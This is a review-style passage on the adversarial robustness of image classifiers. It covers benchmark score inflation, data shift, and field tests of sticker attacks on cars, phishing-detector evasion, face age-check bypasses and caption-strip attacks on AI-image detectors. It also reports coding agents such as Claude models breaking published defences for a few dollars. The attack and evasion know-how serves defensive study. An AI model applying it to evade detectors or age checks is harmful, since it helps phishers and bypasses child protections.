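The results show that a standard pose and a narrow range of colours are not enough to make an ordinarily trained network robust. This agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found for upright CIFAR-10 images. The results don't show that restricting the images makes networks more vulnerable, because the medical and natural datasets also differed in their tasks, in how subtle the differences between classes were, and often in how well the networks performed without an attack.

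The images were also less restricted than they look. Radiographers can standardise how patients stand, but patients' ribs, hearts and body fat still vary. Konz and Mazurowski estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of independent quantities needed to describe its images without losing much information. The estimates for CheXpert and CIFAR-10 were both roughly 15 to 17.

Ma and colleagues randomly rotated, shifted and flipped their training images, which removed part of the restriction. This common practice helps when images are scarce, but it also trains the network to handle poses that never occur in the clinic. That probably makes it less robust to pixel changes, as in the rotation tests of Kamath and colleagues. Konz and Mazurowski did not alter their images this way, and their medical networks were still vulnerable.

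Colour is another unused restriction. ResNet-50 takes three colour channels, so a grey X-ray is fed in as three identical copies. An attacker who can change the copies separately may add faint colours that no X-ray contains. A system that accepts only one grey channel and makes the copies itself would prevent this. The attack would then be about 1.7 times weaker if the gradients in the three channels were unrelated. PGD would still have defeated the chest X-ray network, because it needed less than a third of the 1/255 budget.

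Lowering the resolution of the images may do more to protect classifiers. Konz and Mazurowski found that a ResNet-18 lost little accuracy on the radiology tasks when they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels. Yao and colleagues found that halving the resolution of three-dimensional brain scans along each axis made the network noticeably more robust. These findings and the results of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues on photographs at several sizes suggest that some medical classifiers take in far more pixels than they need, which helps attackers. Shrinking the images would be a poor choice for diagnoses that depend on fine detail.

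A fair test would train networks on the same scans with the pose either fixed or varied, use adversarial training in both cases, and compare them under the same attack. Existing results on adversarial training in medicine don't isolate the effect of restriction. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuned medical models that answer questions about images fell to about 25% accuracy under PGD, while an adversarially trained one fell only from 91.5% to 84.5%. That model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which can make useful gradients hard to compute, so a stronger attack might lower its accuracy further. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations consistently found chest X-ray classifiers vulnerable, and that adversarial training left some vulnerability.

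## Why does robustness measured on benchmarks fall on other data?

Most published robust accuracies come from CIFAR-10, MNIST or ImageNet. An operator who applies the same defence to images from a hospital or a factory will often measure lower robust accuracy, for one or more of four reasons. The published score may have been too high because it was measured with a weak attack. The training method may suit the benchmark's images better than the operator's, even if the operator retrains the network. The images may change after training, for example when a lamp ages. Or the attacker may use a kind of perturbation that the training did not include.

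### Scores that were too high from the start

A weak attack overstates robust accuracy. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Researchers broke many of these in batches, including ten detectors in 2017 (Carlini and Wagner), thirteen defences in 2020 (Tramèr and colleagues) and another nine in 2022. The number of weak defences is probably much higher, because researchers get little credit for breaking a single one and usually publish only when a new method breaks several.

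*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which broke eight defences by the same count, found that many of them had gradients useless to PGD. One cause is rounding, which BPDA overcomes. Another is random steps, which give a different gradient on every run, so the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. Very long calculations can also make the gradient vanish or explode, so the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid those calculations.

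Researchers responded by standardising the attack. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth alters random squares of the image using only the classifier's outputs, so it can work even when gradients are useless. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a large-scale study in which AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for almost every defence.

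RobustBench is a public ranking of classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It admits only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input and don't run an optimisation while classifying. These rules exclude rounding defences, DiffPure and Defense-GAN, which AutoAttack alone can't test reliably. The ranking therefore consists mostly of adversarially trained networks and offers little guidance on defences that round or repair their inputs. Croce and colleagues also invite other researchers to submit adaptive attacks, because defenders might otherwise build classifiers that withstand only AutoAttack.

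Scores for adversarial training have held up much better and risen slowly. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network scored 45.8% in 2017. The best network in a large comparison, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), scored 70.7%, and a larger network reached about 74% in 2024. In April 2026, a 2020 network that scored 60.04% still ranked 33rd on RobustBench. Much of the progress came from larger networks and millions of synthetic training images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites a scaling study in which robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some perturbed images fool people too.

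### Can AI agents check the scores?

Checking a published score takes expert time, and the code often no longer runs. For their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code. After a few hours' work on each, they had defences from only 46 papers running, mostly because the others relied on outdated software libraries or lacked instructions. Those 46 papers gave them 51 implementations to attack.

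They then gave the task to AI agents, language models that can write code, run it and revise it after seeing the results. An agent had to produce perturbed versions of 1,000 images, and it succeeded if the defence's accuracy on them fell below half its clean accuracy. The agents worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best single model in the first version of the study, and the table shows for how many of the 51 defences it completed each stage.

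| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier in a usable form | 31 |
| Obtain gradients through the whole defence | 22 |
| Make a single-step FGSM attack work | 13 |
| Break the defence with a many-step attack | 11 |

More than half of the failures came before the agent had a gradient to use. Most of those were problems with code, so they can't be used to judge whether the defence was robust. The models broke none of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library, because their attack code kept calling functions that version lacked.

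The agents did much better on 24 defences from a Google training course, which implement published ideas in short, readable code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of these but only 13% of the research implementations. In the conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), several agents together broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the research ones, and Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research ones. Coding agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

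In the first version, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At that price, the operator of a conveyor could have agents attack the inspection system before every software update. A successful attack shows that the system is vulnerable, but after a failed one the operator should check how far the agent got before drawing any conclusion.

### Methods that suit one collection of images

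The same training method can produce different robustness on a different dataset, so even an accurate benchmark score may not hold on other data. Ding and colleagues showed this with gamma mapping, an ordinary exposure adjustment that replaces each pixel value x, between 0 and 1, with x^γ. A γ below 1 brightens the image and a γ above 1 darkens it. They made versions of CIFAR-10 with γ from 0.6 to 1.4, trained new networks on each version, and tested them on images with the same adjustment.

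Clean accuracy was almost the same at every exposure with ordinary training, but both clean and robust accuracy varied widely with adversarial training. The images showed the same ships and dogs at each exposure, and gamma mapping is reversible, so it loses no information apart from rounding. Measuring only the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks would not have revealed the effect of exposure.

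One possible reason is that a change in exposure gives an attacker with the same budget more power over some parts of the picture and less over others. The budget stays at 8 levels out of 255, but exposure changes how much contrast the picture has at each brightness. At γ = 0.6, brightening compresses the contrast among light pixels, so for a pixel with an original value of 204, a change of 8 levels in the adjusted image corresponds to about 12 levels in the original. At γ = 1.4, it corresponds to about 6. For a dark pixel with an original value of 26, the same change corresponds to about 5 levels at γ = 0.6 and about 14 at γ = 1.4.

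A dimmer lamp on the conveyor would simply reduce the contrast of the cracks. If the camera records brightness in proportion to the light, halving the light would reduce a crack's contrast from 77 levels to about 38. A budget of 8 levels would then be about a fifth of the crack's contrast instead of a tenth. A robust accuracy measured under the bright lamp would not apply under the dim one, even if the network were retrained there.

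Choices that work well on one dataset can also work poorly on another. The table shows the robust accuracy that Ding and colleagues measured for adversarially trained networks of different widths. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 for the digits and 8/255 for the photographs.

| Images | Width 0.25 | Width 1 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white digits | 96.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Digits blurred over 5 × 5 squares | 77.1% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
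| Original CIFAR-10 | 35.0% | 45.5% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10 at saturation level 16 | 65.0% | 75.5% | 79.4% |

Choosing the narrowest network lowers robust accuracy by less than two points on black-and-white digits, so a designer might choose it to save computation, but it lowers robust accuracy by more than twelve points on blurred digits. For photographs, the best width is 1 for the original images and 4 for the saturated ones.

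Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy by different amounts on different data. The loss was 11.5 points on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, but only 1.1 points on edge drawings of the same clothes. Both collections are harder than MNIST, but a method that does well on one may not do well on the other. A detector's success can also depend on the benchmark, as Carlini and Wagner found with the one that relied on MNIST's black borders.

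The remedy is to use the operator's own images to choose and test the method. Ding and colleagues leave open how to choose a public benchmark that matches a given application.

### When the images change after training

The gamma experiment retrained a network for every version of the images, but operators usually train a network once and keep using it while the images slowly change. Such a change is called a data shift. Li and colleagues tested 706 networks on 23 kinds of shift to measure the effect on robust accuracy. Eight were image collections with the same classes but from other sources, such as newer photographs, artistic renditions and objects in unusual poses. The other 15 were artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast, each at five levels of severity.

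The attacker perturbed the shifted images with the same budget as in training. Running AutoAttack on every combination would have taken too long, so the team used a method about 32 times faster that gave similar results. In the table, a loss is the average fall in robust accuracy, in percentage points. In the last two columns, the images are unshifted and the attacks are ones that the networks had not trained against.

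| Training | Loss on shifted images | Predicted ceiling | Loss under new attacks | Predicted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 18 | 66% | 18 | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 20 | 71% | 42 | 35% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 27 | 43% | 22 | 52% |

Some shifts reduced robustness far more than average. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with the ℓ∞ budget, robustness fell by 30 points with fog, 32 with altered contrast and 38 on artistic renditions.

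Part of the loss occurs because the network misclassifies more images before any attack. On the shifted images, the highest-scoring network's clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0%, and its robust accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.4%. Of the images it classified correctly before the attack, it withstood the attack on 76% in the original test set and 58% in the shifted set. If that share had stayed at 76%, robust accuracy would have fallen only to about 58%. So about half of the 26-point loss came from additional errors on unattacked images, and the other half came from attacks that succeeded more often on images the network had classified correctly.

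Li and colleagues stress that the most robust networks lost the most, and describe the returns from better benchmark scores as diminishing. This is true of the loss in percentage points, but less so of the loss as a share of each network's original robust accuracy. The top network kept 63% of its robust accuracy on shifted images, while one of the weakest, which started at 43.3%, kept 58%. A higher benchmark score was still an advantage after the shift, but a smaller one than on the benchmark.

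### Predicting the loss

For most of the shifts, robust accuracy on shifted images rose linearly with robust accuracy on the benchmark. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) had found that standard accuracy on the original test set also predicted standard accuracy on new image collections well.

The ceilings in the table come from extending these lines to a network with 100% robust accuracy on the benchmark. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with the ℓ∞ budget, that network would score only 66% on shifted images. This prediction assumes that the trend continues far beyond 70.7%, the best score in the data, and that future training methods resemble current ones, so it is better evidence about the next few points of progress than about a perfect network. On ImageNet, ten more points of benchmark robustness brought only about one more point of robustness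 in fog.

The straight-line rule was least accurate for noise, fog, contrast and some unusual image collections, and the networks that departed from it were mostly the strong ones. The HAT method lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9 points. It ranked 22nd on the benchmark but 57th after the team averaged the results for shifted images and new attacks. A factory would expect noise from a failing sensor, fog from a dusty lens and lost contrast from an ageing lamp, so a conveyor operator should test for all three directly.

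The team also found a way to estimate robust accuracy without labelling the new images. They counted how often pairs of networks gave the same answer on adversarial examples, and found that agreement on shifted images closely followed agreement on the benchmark. The relationship was nearly perfect for a newer set of CIFAR-like photographs and only slightly weaker for one type of noise. But the method needs a group of robust networks, and an operator may have only one.

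Training a classifier to handle ordinary corruptions such as fog and noise evidently does not make it robust to attacks, on either original or shifted images. CARD-Deck, which led RobustBench's separate ranking for such corruptions, kept 83.5% clean accuracy on the shifted CIFAR-10 images, but its robust accuracy was 1.0% on the original images and 0.5% on the shifted ones.

### Would more training data help?

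A network trained on almost every kind of picture should make fewer errors when pictures are altered. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 networks trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The test images were artistic renditions and ImageNet pictures altered with random perturbations, geometric masks, pasted-in objects and ordinary corruptions. They did not limit the size of the changes or use any information about the networks to choose them. The tests therefore measure robustness to unfamiliar images more than robustness to an attacker who searches for a network's weaknesses.

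The average share of correctly classified images that an alteration caused a network to mislabel followed

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images}).$$

By this formula, training on about 18,000 times as many images (22 billion instead of 1.2 million) lowers the success rate from 36% to 23%. Making a network ten times larger lowered it by about as much, 13.4 points. Neither figure isolates the effect of data or network size, because the networks trained on more data also tended to be larger.

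The quality of the training data seemed to matter more than the quantity. The most robust network, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected collection, and attacks against it succeeded 10.3% of the time. Networks trained on roughly 155 times as many images did slightly worse. Some networks trained on captioned pictures from the web did poorly given how much data they were trained on. The conveyor operator would probably gain more from a few thousand frames taken under different lamps and with different batches of metal than from another million ordinary ones.

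### Adversarial training and misleading clues

Adversarial training can change how a data shift affects a network. Suppose the operator photographed most of the cracked brackets on an afternoon when the lamp was dim. Darkness is then correlated with the label "reject" in the training images, and a network may rely on this spurious feature as well as on the crack. After the operator replaces the lamp, darkness no longer helps to identify cracked brackets.

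Earlier work had found that adversarial training makes networks rely more on spurious features. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, show that it can increase or decrease that reliance, depending on how often the spurious feature indicates the correct label and how easy the true feature is to recognise. They analyse a simplified version of adversarial training in which a first classifier trains on clean data, an attacker perturbs the data against it, and a second classifier trains on the perturbed data.

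Both effects can arise in a simple example. Each feature has an average value of 1 when it points to the correct label and −1 when it points to the wrong one. The true feature is always right, so its average is 1. A spurious feature that is right 75% of the time has an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.4 moves both features 0.4 towards the wrong label, leaving averages of 0.6 and 0.1. The true feature goes from twice as strong as the spurious one to six times as strong, so the second classifier relies on it more.

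Now suppose the true feature is only half as strong, like a faint crack, and the spurious feature is right 95% of the time. The attack lowers the true feature's average from 0.5 to 0.1 and the spurious feature's from 0.9 to 0.5. The spurious feature's average was 1.8 times the true feature's and is now 5 times as large, so training on the attacked data makes the classifier rely more on the lamp.

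Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern with full adversarial training, but only on artificial data with features drawn from normal distributions. In inspection, the features that matter are often faint, so their result is a reason to photograph good and bad parts under the same range of conditions before using adversarial training.

### Narrow domains and a change of camera

A restricted input distribution should have fewer shifts, because the operator controls the camera. But when a shift does happen, the network's training data may contain nothing like it. Two studies from 2026 tested this in narrow domains. Both measured accuracy without attacks, but robust accuracy on the same images can't be higher.

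Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark to Deployment*, trained networks to identify the construction of a fabric, such as jersey, twill or satin, from a photograph. Their dataset has about 10,000 photographs in 14 classes. They found that 29% of the test images were exact copies of training images, which had raised the apparent accuracy from about 86% to 91%. This kind of error is easy to make with fixed cameras, because successive frames of the same part are nearly identical. Randomly splitting conveyor frames could put one photograph of a bracket in the training set and another in the test set.

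With the copies removed, the best network scored 85.5% on a random test set but only 58.0% on photographs from archives, although it had trained on other pictures of the same kinds of fabric. The archive photographs were framed differently and often showed a ruler at the edge. The two scores are not perfectly comparable, because the archive test covered only seven of the classes. The network was also overconfident. To be 95% accurate on the samples it labelled without human help, the software could have labelled only 1.6% of samples that way.

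Training with strong random variations in scale and framing raised accuracy to 64.0%. Averaging the network's predictions for three crops from the centre of each picture, which leave out most of the edge, raised it to 72.8%. The share of samples that the software could label automatically at 95% accuracy rose to 32.7%.

These remedies could conflict with robustness to pixel changes. Kamath and colleagues found that training on rotated pictures lowered robust accuracy on upright ones, and training on strong variations in framing might do the same. Cropping avoids this loss if the edge never contains useful information, and it prevents an attacker from changing the pixels there.

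Hospitals have similar problems when they buy a new scanner. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and to judge breast density in mammograms. They trained on images from one make of scanner and tested on images from others. They matched the proportion of each diagnosis or density class between the groups of images, so differences in label frequency could not explain the results.

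Performance on chest X-rays fell substantially when the networks were switched to images from Philips scanners, but rose when they were switched away from them. A shift can therefore make images easier or harder to classify. For mammograms, the drop in performance varied by scanner.

Researchers often prepare for such changes by altering the brightness, contrast or sharpness of existing test images. These simple tests consistently understated the fall on Philips scanners and missed the improvement in the other direction. Stammel and colleagues instead trained a generative model to redraw each patient's image as if another scanner had taken it. Across all the chest X-ray networks, the correlation between the predicted and real changes was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best simple test. For mammograms, the generative model's correlation was 0.69, and for one scanner its predictions were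 hardly closer than those of a simple brightness adjustment. The model also needs images from the new scanner, but not their diagnoses.

A factory has an easier option because it can photograph the same part again. Before replacing a lamp or lens, the operator can photograph a few hundred brackets, some known to be cracked and others known to be sound, with both the old and new equipment. Comparing the classifier's accuracy on the two sets of photographs directly measures the change in clean accuracy, and running an adaptive attack on both sets measures the change in robust accuracy.

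### Attacks that training did not include

Even if the images stay the same, an attacker can use perturbations that differ from those used in training. Li and colleagues tested their networks against six other attacks. One used the same norm as in training with a larger budget, and another used a different norm. Two limited how different the image looked, as measured by a network that approximates human judgements of similarity. The last two, ReColor and StAdv, shifted colours and slightly warped shapes. The robustness of the most robust network on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.7% to an average of 35.8%.

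CIFAR-10 networks trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 had the largest average loss, 42 points. Some of this loss is due to the larger budgets of the new attacks. These included an ℓ2 budget of 1, twice the training budget, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. A loss against a much stronger attacker is less surprising than a loss against a different kind of attacker of equal strength.

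Robustness carried over better to attacks that were more similar to the training attack. Robust accuracy under the training attack predicted robust accuracy under larger budgets, other norms and colour shifts well. But for CIFAR-10 networks trained with the ℓ∞ budget, it barely predicted resistance to warping or to one of the similarity-based attacks. Years of progress on the usual ranking have therefore done little to improve resistance to those attacks.

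Training against a different attack mostly shifted which attacks the networks were vulnerable to. The table shows CIFAR-10 networks trained in several ways. The third column averages results for two attacks, one with an ℓ∞ budget of 12/255 and one with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The last column averages results for the four attacks on colour, shape and similarity.

| Attack used in training | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | Other norm attacks | Colour, shape and similarity |
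|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ perturbations | 49.4% | 45.5% | 19.1% |
| Colour shifts | 8.5% | 18.1% | 16.4% |
| Warping | 0.1% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| Similarity-based | 28.6% | 33.1% | 48.4% |
| Mixture of four kinds | 39.9% | 41.7% | 25.0% |

The 48.4% looks like a success for similarity-based training, but two of the four attacks in that column were of the kind the network had trained against. It also lost about 21 points under the standard attack. Training on a mixture gave more even results, but did worse than ℓ∞ training on both kinds of norm attack. (The first network in the table is smaller than the others, so small differences mean little.)

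A few methods did better than their benchmark scores would predict. One, which fixes the length of the network's internal feature vectors, ranked 70th on the standard test but third overall after Li and colleagues included shifted images and new attacks. It scored 46.2% on average against the new attacks, compared with 53.8% against the standard one. They consider methods like this promising. But the new attacks were not adapted to each network, and fixing the length of the features might make some of these attacks less effective without making the network more robust. An adaptive attack would be needed to check whether the network is more robust.

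Gilmer and colleagues doubted that real attackers need small perturbations. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) similarly states that most real attacks on machine learning differ from the norm-bounded attacks studied in research. It tests plainly visible changes that people could make with common image-editing software.

Zimmerli and colleagues tested whether training against one visible change protects against similar ones. They drew semi-transparent patterns of coloured shapes on half of the ImageNet training pictures and continued training a ResNet-50 on the resulting set. The network became much more robust to these masks, and the protection carried over to masks with different shapes, but not to masks in new colours. Six human volunteers, choosing among ten classes, named more than 93% of the objects correctly even with the most opaque masks.

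An operator who trains the conveyor's classifier on brackets with black stickers might therefore find that it works on black stickers of other shapes but fails on silver tape. If the inspection doesn't need colour, a grey-scale camera would partly solve this, because it reduces every coloured sticker to a shade of grey. Training could then cover the whole range of shades, which is far smaller than the range of colours.

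## What have tests on deployed systems found?

The classifier is only one part of a deployed system, which may also combine several frames, check other evidence or pass doubtful cases to a person. Attackers also usually can't see the network. These conditions can make a laboratory attack fail in practice, but real attackers also have options that laboratory threat models leave out.

### Sticker attacks on commercial cars

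Many new cars read road signs with a camera behind the windscreen and show the driver the speed limit or an approaching stop sign. They typically use an object detector, a network that locates and labels objects in a picture. A hiding attack stops the detector from finding a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it find a sign that isn't there.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed signs that consistently fooled one commercial system on the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general. They took hiding attacks from three published papers and tried them on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Because they had no access to the cars' networks, they designed the stickers to fool two public networks and tested whether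 the cars would make the same mistakes. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public network.

The team drove past each altered sign three times. Two combinations hid the sign every time, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks were tested on networks they were not designed for. Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the gap, because the team's versions did about as well as the originals, or better, against public networks. The attack with the highest published rate on unfamiliar networks, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes. Laboratory tests can therefore overstate the effectiveness of attacks as well as defences.

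All 84 runs failed, which makes a high average success rate across the 28 combinations unlikely, but three runs per combination are too few to rule out an occasional success for any one of them. The attacker had no knowledge of the network and could alter only the surface of the sign, but the stickers did not have to stay within a pixel budget or match the sign's standard colours.

### Cars that remember signs

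Once a sign had been in view for one second, three of the four cars kept it in memory for at least a minute after the team hid it. They cleared it only when they passed the sign's location. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work during the whole approach, while one that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once.

Suppose an attack works with probability x in each of m short intervals, independently. Its chances of success over the whole approach are then

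$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-x)^m.$$

With x = 0.5 and five intervals, an attack that hides a sign succeeds 3% of the time, and one that makes a sign appear succeeds 97% of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied a similar calculation to measurements on public networks, the success rates of the three hiding attacks fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45%, and from 48% to 5%, even though the attacker had full access to the networks. For one paper's attacks on unfamiliar networks, the calculated rates were 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for making one appear.

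The team thinks memory is a major reason the attacks failed on the cars, but it can't be the only one. Both successful attacks were on a car with this kind of memory, and the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign reader. Differences between the cars' networks and the public ones probably mattered too.

The low test speed also favoured the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would hide it for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and 60% at 25 mph. The team tested only on sunny afternoons, so the results don't show how the cars or the stickers perform in rain or at night.

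A conveyor operator could use the same idea by photographing each bracket several times and rejecting it if the classifier finds a crack in any picture. An attacker would then have to hide the crack in every one. The pictures would need to differ in angle or lighting, because a sticker that works in one picture would probably work in an identical one. Each extra picture also raises the chance of rejecting a sound bracket.

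### What attackers have been seen to do

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. They found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system looks for phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the system was uncertain about 9,000 pages, most of them unlike anything in its training data. The researchers published screenshots of 100 evasive pages from this analysis. The tricks had been known for decades. These tricks included restyling company names and stretching logos, according to Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based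 Phishing Detection Models*.

Apruzzese and colleagues explain that attackers choose whichever working method takes the fewest resources. In a 2021 competition, teams tried to get phishing pages past a hidden detection system with as few queries as possible. The teams in first and third place used 320 and 608 queries and relied only on their own expertise. Real systems can make querying difficult. The first of several layers in Facebook's spam filter, for example, are meant to block attacks at scale, and the filter doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily learn from each attempt.

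This evidence doesn't rule out more sophisticated attacks. A well-designed perturbation would make the phishing system confident that a page was harmless, so the page would not appear among the 9,000 uncertain ones. An attack that nobody noticed wouldn't appear in an incident database either. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. Costs have also changed since 2022. Carlini and colleagues found that coding agents can now carry out some gradient attacks on published defences for a few dollars.

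### Leaving out what the system looks for

Ji and colleagues tested phishing detection systems on 451,514 real phishing pages collected between 2021 and 2023. Most of the systems look for a company logo, compare it with a stored list, and check whether the web address belongs to that company. The table shows the share of phishing pages that four systems caught and how often they flagged snapshots of legitimate websites.

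| System | What it compares | Caught, listed brands | Caught, all brands | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | Logos | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| Involution | Logos | 84.8% | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| PhishIntention | Logos, plus a check for a login page | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0% |
| VisualPhishNet | Whole screenshots | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% |

PhishIntention raised no false alarms, partly because it ignores pages that don't ask for login details. Phishers can break this data constraint, for example by showing a QR code instead of a login form. In a varied sample of 4,190 phishing pages, more than half did not count as login pages.

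Ji and colleagues also examined 1,000 missed pages for each of four logo-based systems. About 60% had visible differences, such as a missing, recoloured or moved logo. About a fifth of those differences were outdated logos, which the phisher may have copied without trying to evade detection. The other 40% looked much like the real pages. Many of their logos scored just below the threshold for a match, which the team suggests may indicate deliberate adversarial changes. This is weak evidence, since a missed logo usually scores below the threshold anyway, and a good copy would be only slightly below it.

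In a controlled test, the team gave genuine web pages fake addresses and altered or removed some of the logos. Phishpedia flagged 67.7% of the pages with unaltered logos, 58.8% of those whose logos had small adversarial perturbations, and 11.4% of those with no logo. The perturbations might have worked better if the team had designed them separately for each system, but removing a logo takes no computation.

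The phisher controls every pixel of the page and is limited mainly by the need to convince a person. A missing logo might make some visitors suspicious. Nobody at the conveyor would notice that something is missing, so its software should reject any frame in which it can't find the whole bracket, instead of passing every frame in which it finds no crack.

### Face checks on the user's own phone

Some online services estimate a user's age from a selfie. These images are fairly restricted, because the service can ask for a single face, close to the camera and looking straight ahead. But the user controls the camera and everything in front of it, so these restrictions do little to constrain an attacker.

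When the UK began to require age checks for adult content in July 2025, reporters got past the check on Discord, a chat service, with a picture of a video-game character, according to PC Gamer's *Brits can get around Discord's age verification*. In PinkNews' *Users claim Discord’s age verification test can be tricked* (2025), a user describes passing a second check, which asks the person to open and close their mouth, by changing the character's expression in the game. The second check was meant to limit what an attacker could submit, but a fake face could also produce the movement it tested for.

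In a survey of 1,270 British children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, a third of the children said they had got round an online age check in the previous two months, with methods such as false birthdays and borrowed identity documents (Euronews, 2026). One mother said the system had accepted her 12-year-old son as 15 after he drew a moustache on his face. The Age Verification Providers Association's *Response to Internet Matters report* dismisses such stories as anecdotes about poorly built systems that would fail certification tests.

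A controlled test suggests that a drawn moustache is not a very effective disguise. In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) digitally added facial hair and make-up to photographs of children. They tested seven publicly available age-estimation models on three collections of photographs. The table shows how often a child correctly classified as under 13 in the original photograph was classified as 13 or older in the altered one.

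| Digital change | Average share of answers changed |
|---|---|
| Beard stubble | 20.8% |
| Lipstick | 9.9% |
| Eye make-up | 4.8% |
| Moustache | 2.5% |

The results varied greatly between models. Stubble changed up to 61% of one model's correct answers but at most 7.3% of another's. On average, the models judged about 12% of the children to be 13 or older from the unaltered photographs, so some children could pass without any disguise. Passing this way is the simplest form of Gilmer and colleagues' test set attack. Sarridis and colleagues found that adding a small number of altered pictures to the training data made models more robust. They did not test commercial services or make-up on real faces, so the figures don't show how often the disguises work in practice.

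A conveyor operator is in a stronger position because they own the camera and can lock its housing. A supplier who photographed the brackets and uploaded the pictures would have the same freedom as a user with a phone.

### AI-image detectors and sharing platforms

Social media platforms shrink and compress every picture that users upload, which constrains attackers because it might erase small perturbations. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) tested whether an attacker could overcome this constraint. They attacked systems that distinguish AI-generated images from photographs, and simulated resizing, compression and screenshot distortions.

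The attacker could change only a strip across the top or bottom of the picture, where a meme usually has its caption. The strip covered 22% of the picture's height, and each pixel value in it could change by at most 16/255. The attacker knew the network and ran PGD through random versions of the platform's processing, averaging the gradients so that the perturbation would survive most of them.

The table shows results for a detector based on CLIP when the attacker used the bottom strip. The second attack applied the same pattern to every image.

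| Condition | Accuracy | AUC | AI images accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.0% | 99.6% | 5.5% |
| Separate perturbation for each image | 88.5% | 70.5% | 78.0% |
| One pattern for all images | 82.5% | 92.3% | 34.5% |

The figures for separate perturbations are inconsistent. The paper describes a test set with equal numbers of real and AI-generated images. If 78% of the AI images were accepted as real, at least 39% of all answers would be wrong, so accuracy could not exceed 61%. The results for the single pattern are consistent, and they are enough to show that the attack can work within a narrow strip and after simulated processing.

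The study does not compare the attack with and without that processing, so it doesn't show how much protection the processing gave. The near-perfect accuracy without an attack may not carry over to real platforms. The real photographs came from STL-10, whose images are only 96 pixels square, and the team enlarged them to 224 pixels, so a network could have learned to recognise the blur of enlargement instead of signs of AI generation.

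The conveyor's software can overwrite the bare belt, but a platform can't overwrite the strip because ordinary users put captions there. Limiting an attacker to one part of the image therefore gives much more protection when the rest of the system doesn't need that part.

### Patches that hide a person

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) studied patches that a person could wear to avoid detection. They tested six object detectors and five small vision-language models. The vision-language models take a picture and a written instruction and reply in text, here with the coordinates of a box around the person.

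The team had full access to each model and computed one square patch per model to use on every image. The patch covered the centre of the person, and its sides were half as long as the shorter side of the box around the person. It could use any colour a printer can reproduce. The team designed the patches for printing but added them to the pictures digitally, so the results don't include the losses caused by printers, folds in clothing or cameras.

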